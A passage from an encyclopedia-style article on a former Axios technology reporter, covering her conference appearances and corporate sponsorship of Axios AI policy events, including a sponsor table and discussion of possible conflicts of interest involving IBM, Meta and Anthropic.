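- "Who Protects the Public in the Age of AI?" on 8 April, with Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, about online radicalisation, young users and content moderation; and
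- "Governing AI Isn't Optional Anymore" on 9 April, about how companies check AI systems for accuracy and compliance before using them. HumanX's *Navrina Singh* lists the founder of Credo AI, an AI governance company, for this session.

The conference does not state Gold's role. She probably moderated, at least on 8 April, because its description calls the session a "conversation with Commissioner Magnus Brunner". HumanX later moved all three to a list of previous sessions but published no account of what the speakers said.

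The Federation of American Scientists lists Gold as the emcee of one of its events, without giving the event's title or date. The accompanying biography describes her as senior technology policy reporter and co-author of AI+ Government, so the event dates from her last role at Axios.

### Sponsorship of Axios events

Companies and other organisations sponsor Axios' larger events. Axios names the sponsors in its published accounts but does not say how much they pay. Its accounts of the Markey and Bennet happy hours mention no sponsor.

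| Event | Sponsors | Speakers in sponsored segments |
|---|---|---|
| Washington reception, 7 September 2023 | IBM | Darío Gil of IBM Research; Kevin Murphy of NASA |
| Washington, 28 February 2024 | IBM | Darío Gil; Rob Sherman of Meta |
| New York summit, 4 June 2025 | BCG, Booking Holdings, Snyk, Varonis, Workato | Executives from BCG, Snyk, Varonis and Workato |
| Washington summit, 17 September 2025 | Center for Audit Quality, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intuit | Representatives of all three; Katie Harbath of Anchor Change |
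| Washington reception, 24 March 2026 | Anthropic | Peter McCrory of Anthropic |
| Washington summit, 25 March 2026 | Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Allison, Anthropic, Build American AI, Skydio, UnitedHealth Group | Executives from Accenture Federal Services, Adobe, Anthropic and UnitedHealth Group |

Sponsors' speakers appear in segments called "View from the Top". The invitation to the February 2024 event, Axios' *Modeling Innovation* (2024), lists Curi and Gold's interviewees separately from a View from the Top segment that "Axios will host". According to the invitation, Axios organised the evening to comply with House and Senate ethics rules on widely attended events. The March 2026 summit's event page also lists sponsors' speakers separately, and Axios' written accounts put their remarks under a separate heading.

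Executives often used these segments to promote their products. At the March 2026 summit, Adobe's chief legal officer discussed the company's image generator, and a UnitedHealth executive discussed the accuracy of that company's cost estimates for patients, according to Axios' takeaways. At the New York summit, the chief technology officer of Snyk, which sells software security tools, said companies could not trust that AI-written software was secure, according to Axios (2025).

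A sponsor can still speak about the same policy question as the journalists' guests. In February 2024, Davidson discussed his agency's work on open models, and that same evening Gil and Sherman argued in IBM's segment that open-source AI was good for the industry. Gil's and Sherman's companies had both released open models, so they had a stake in the policy Davidson was preparing.

When Anthropic was a sponsor in March 2026, Gold and Curi were covering the company's dispute with the Pentagon. On the day of the reception, a federal judge called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "troubling", as Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026) noted. Nicholas Johnston, Axios' publisher, conducted Anthropic's segment that evening, rather than either reporter. He interviewed McCrory, the company's head of economics, about how quickly AI was spreading through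 the economy.
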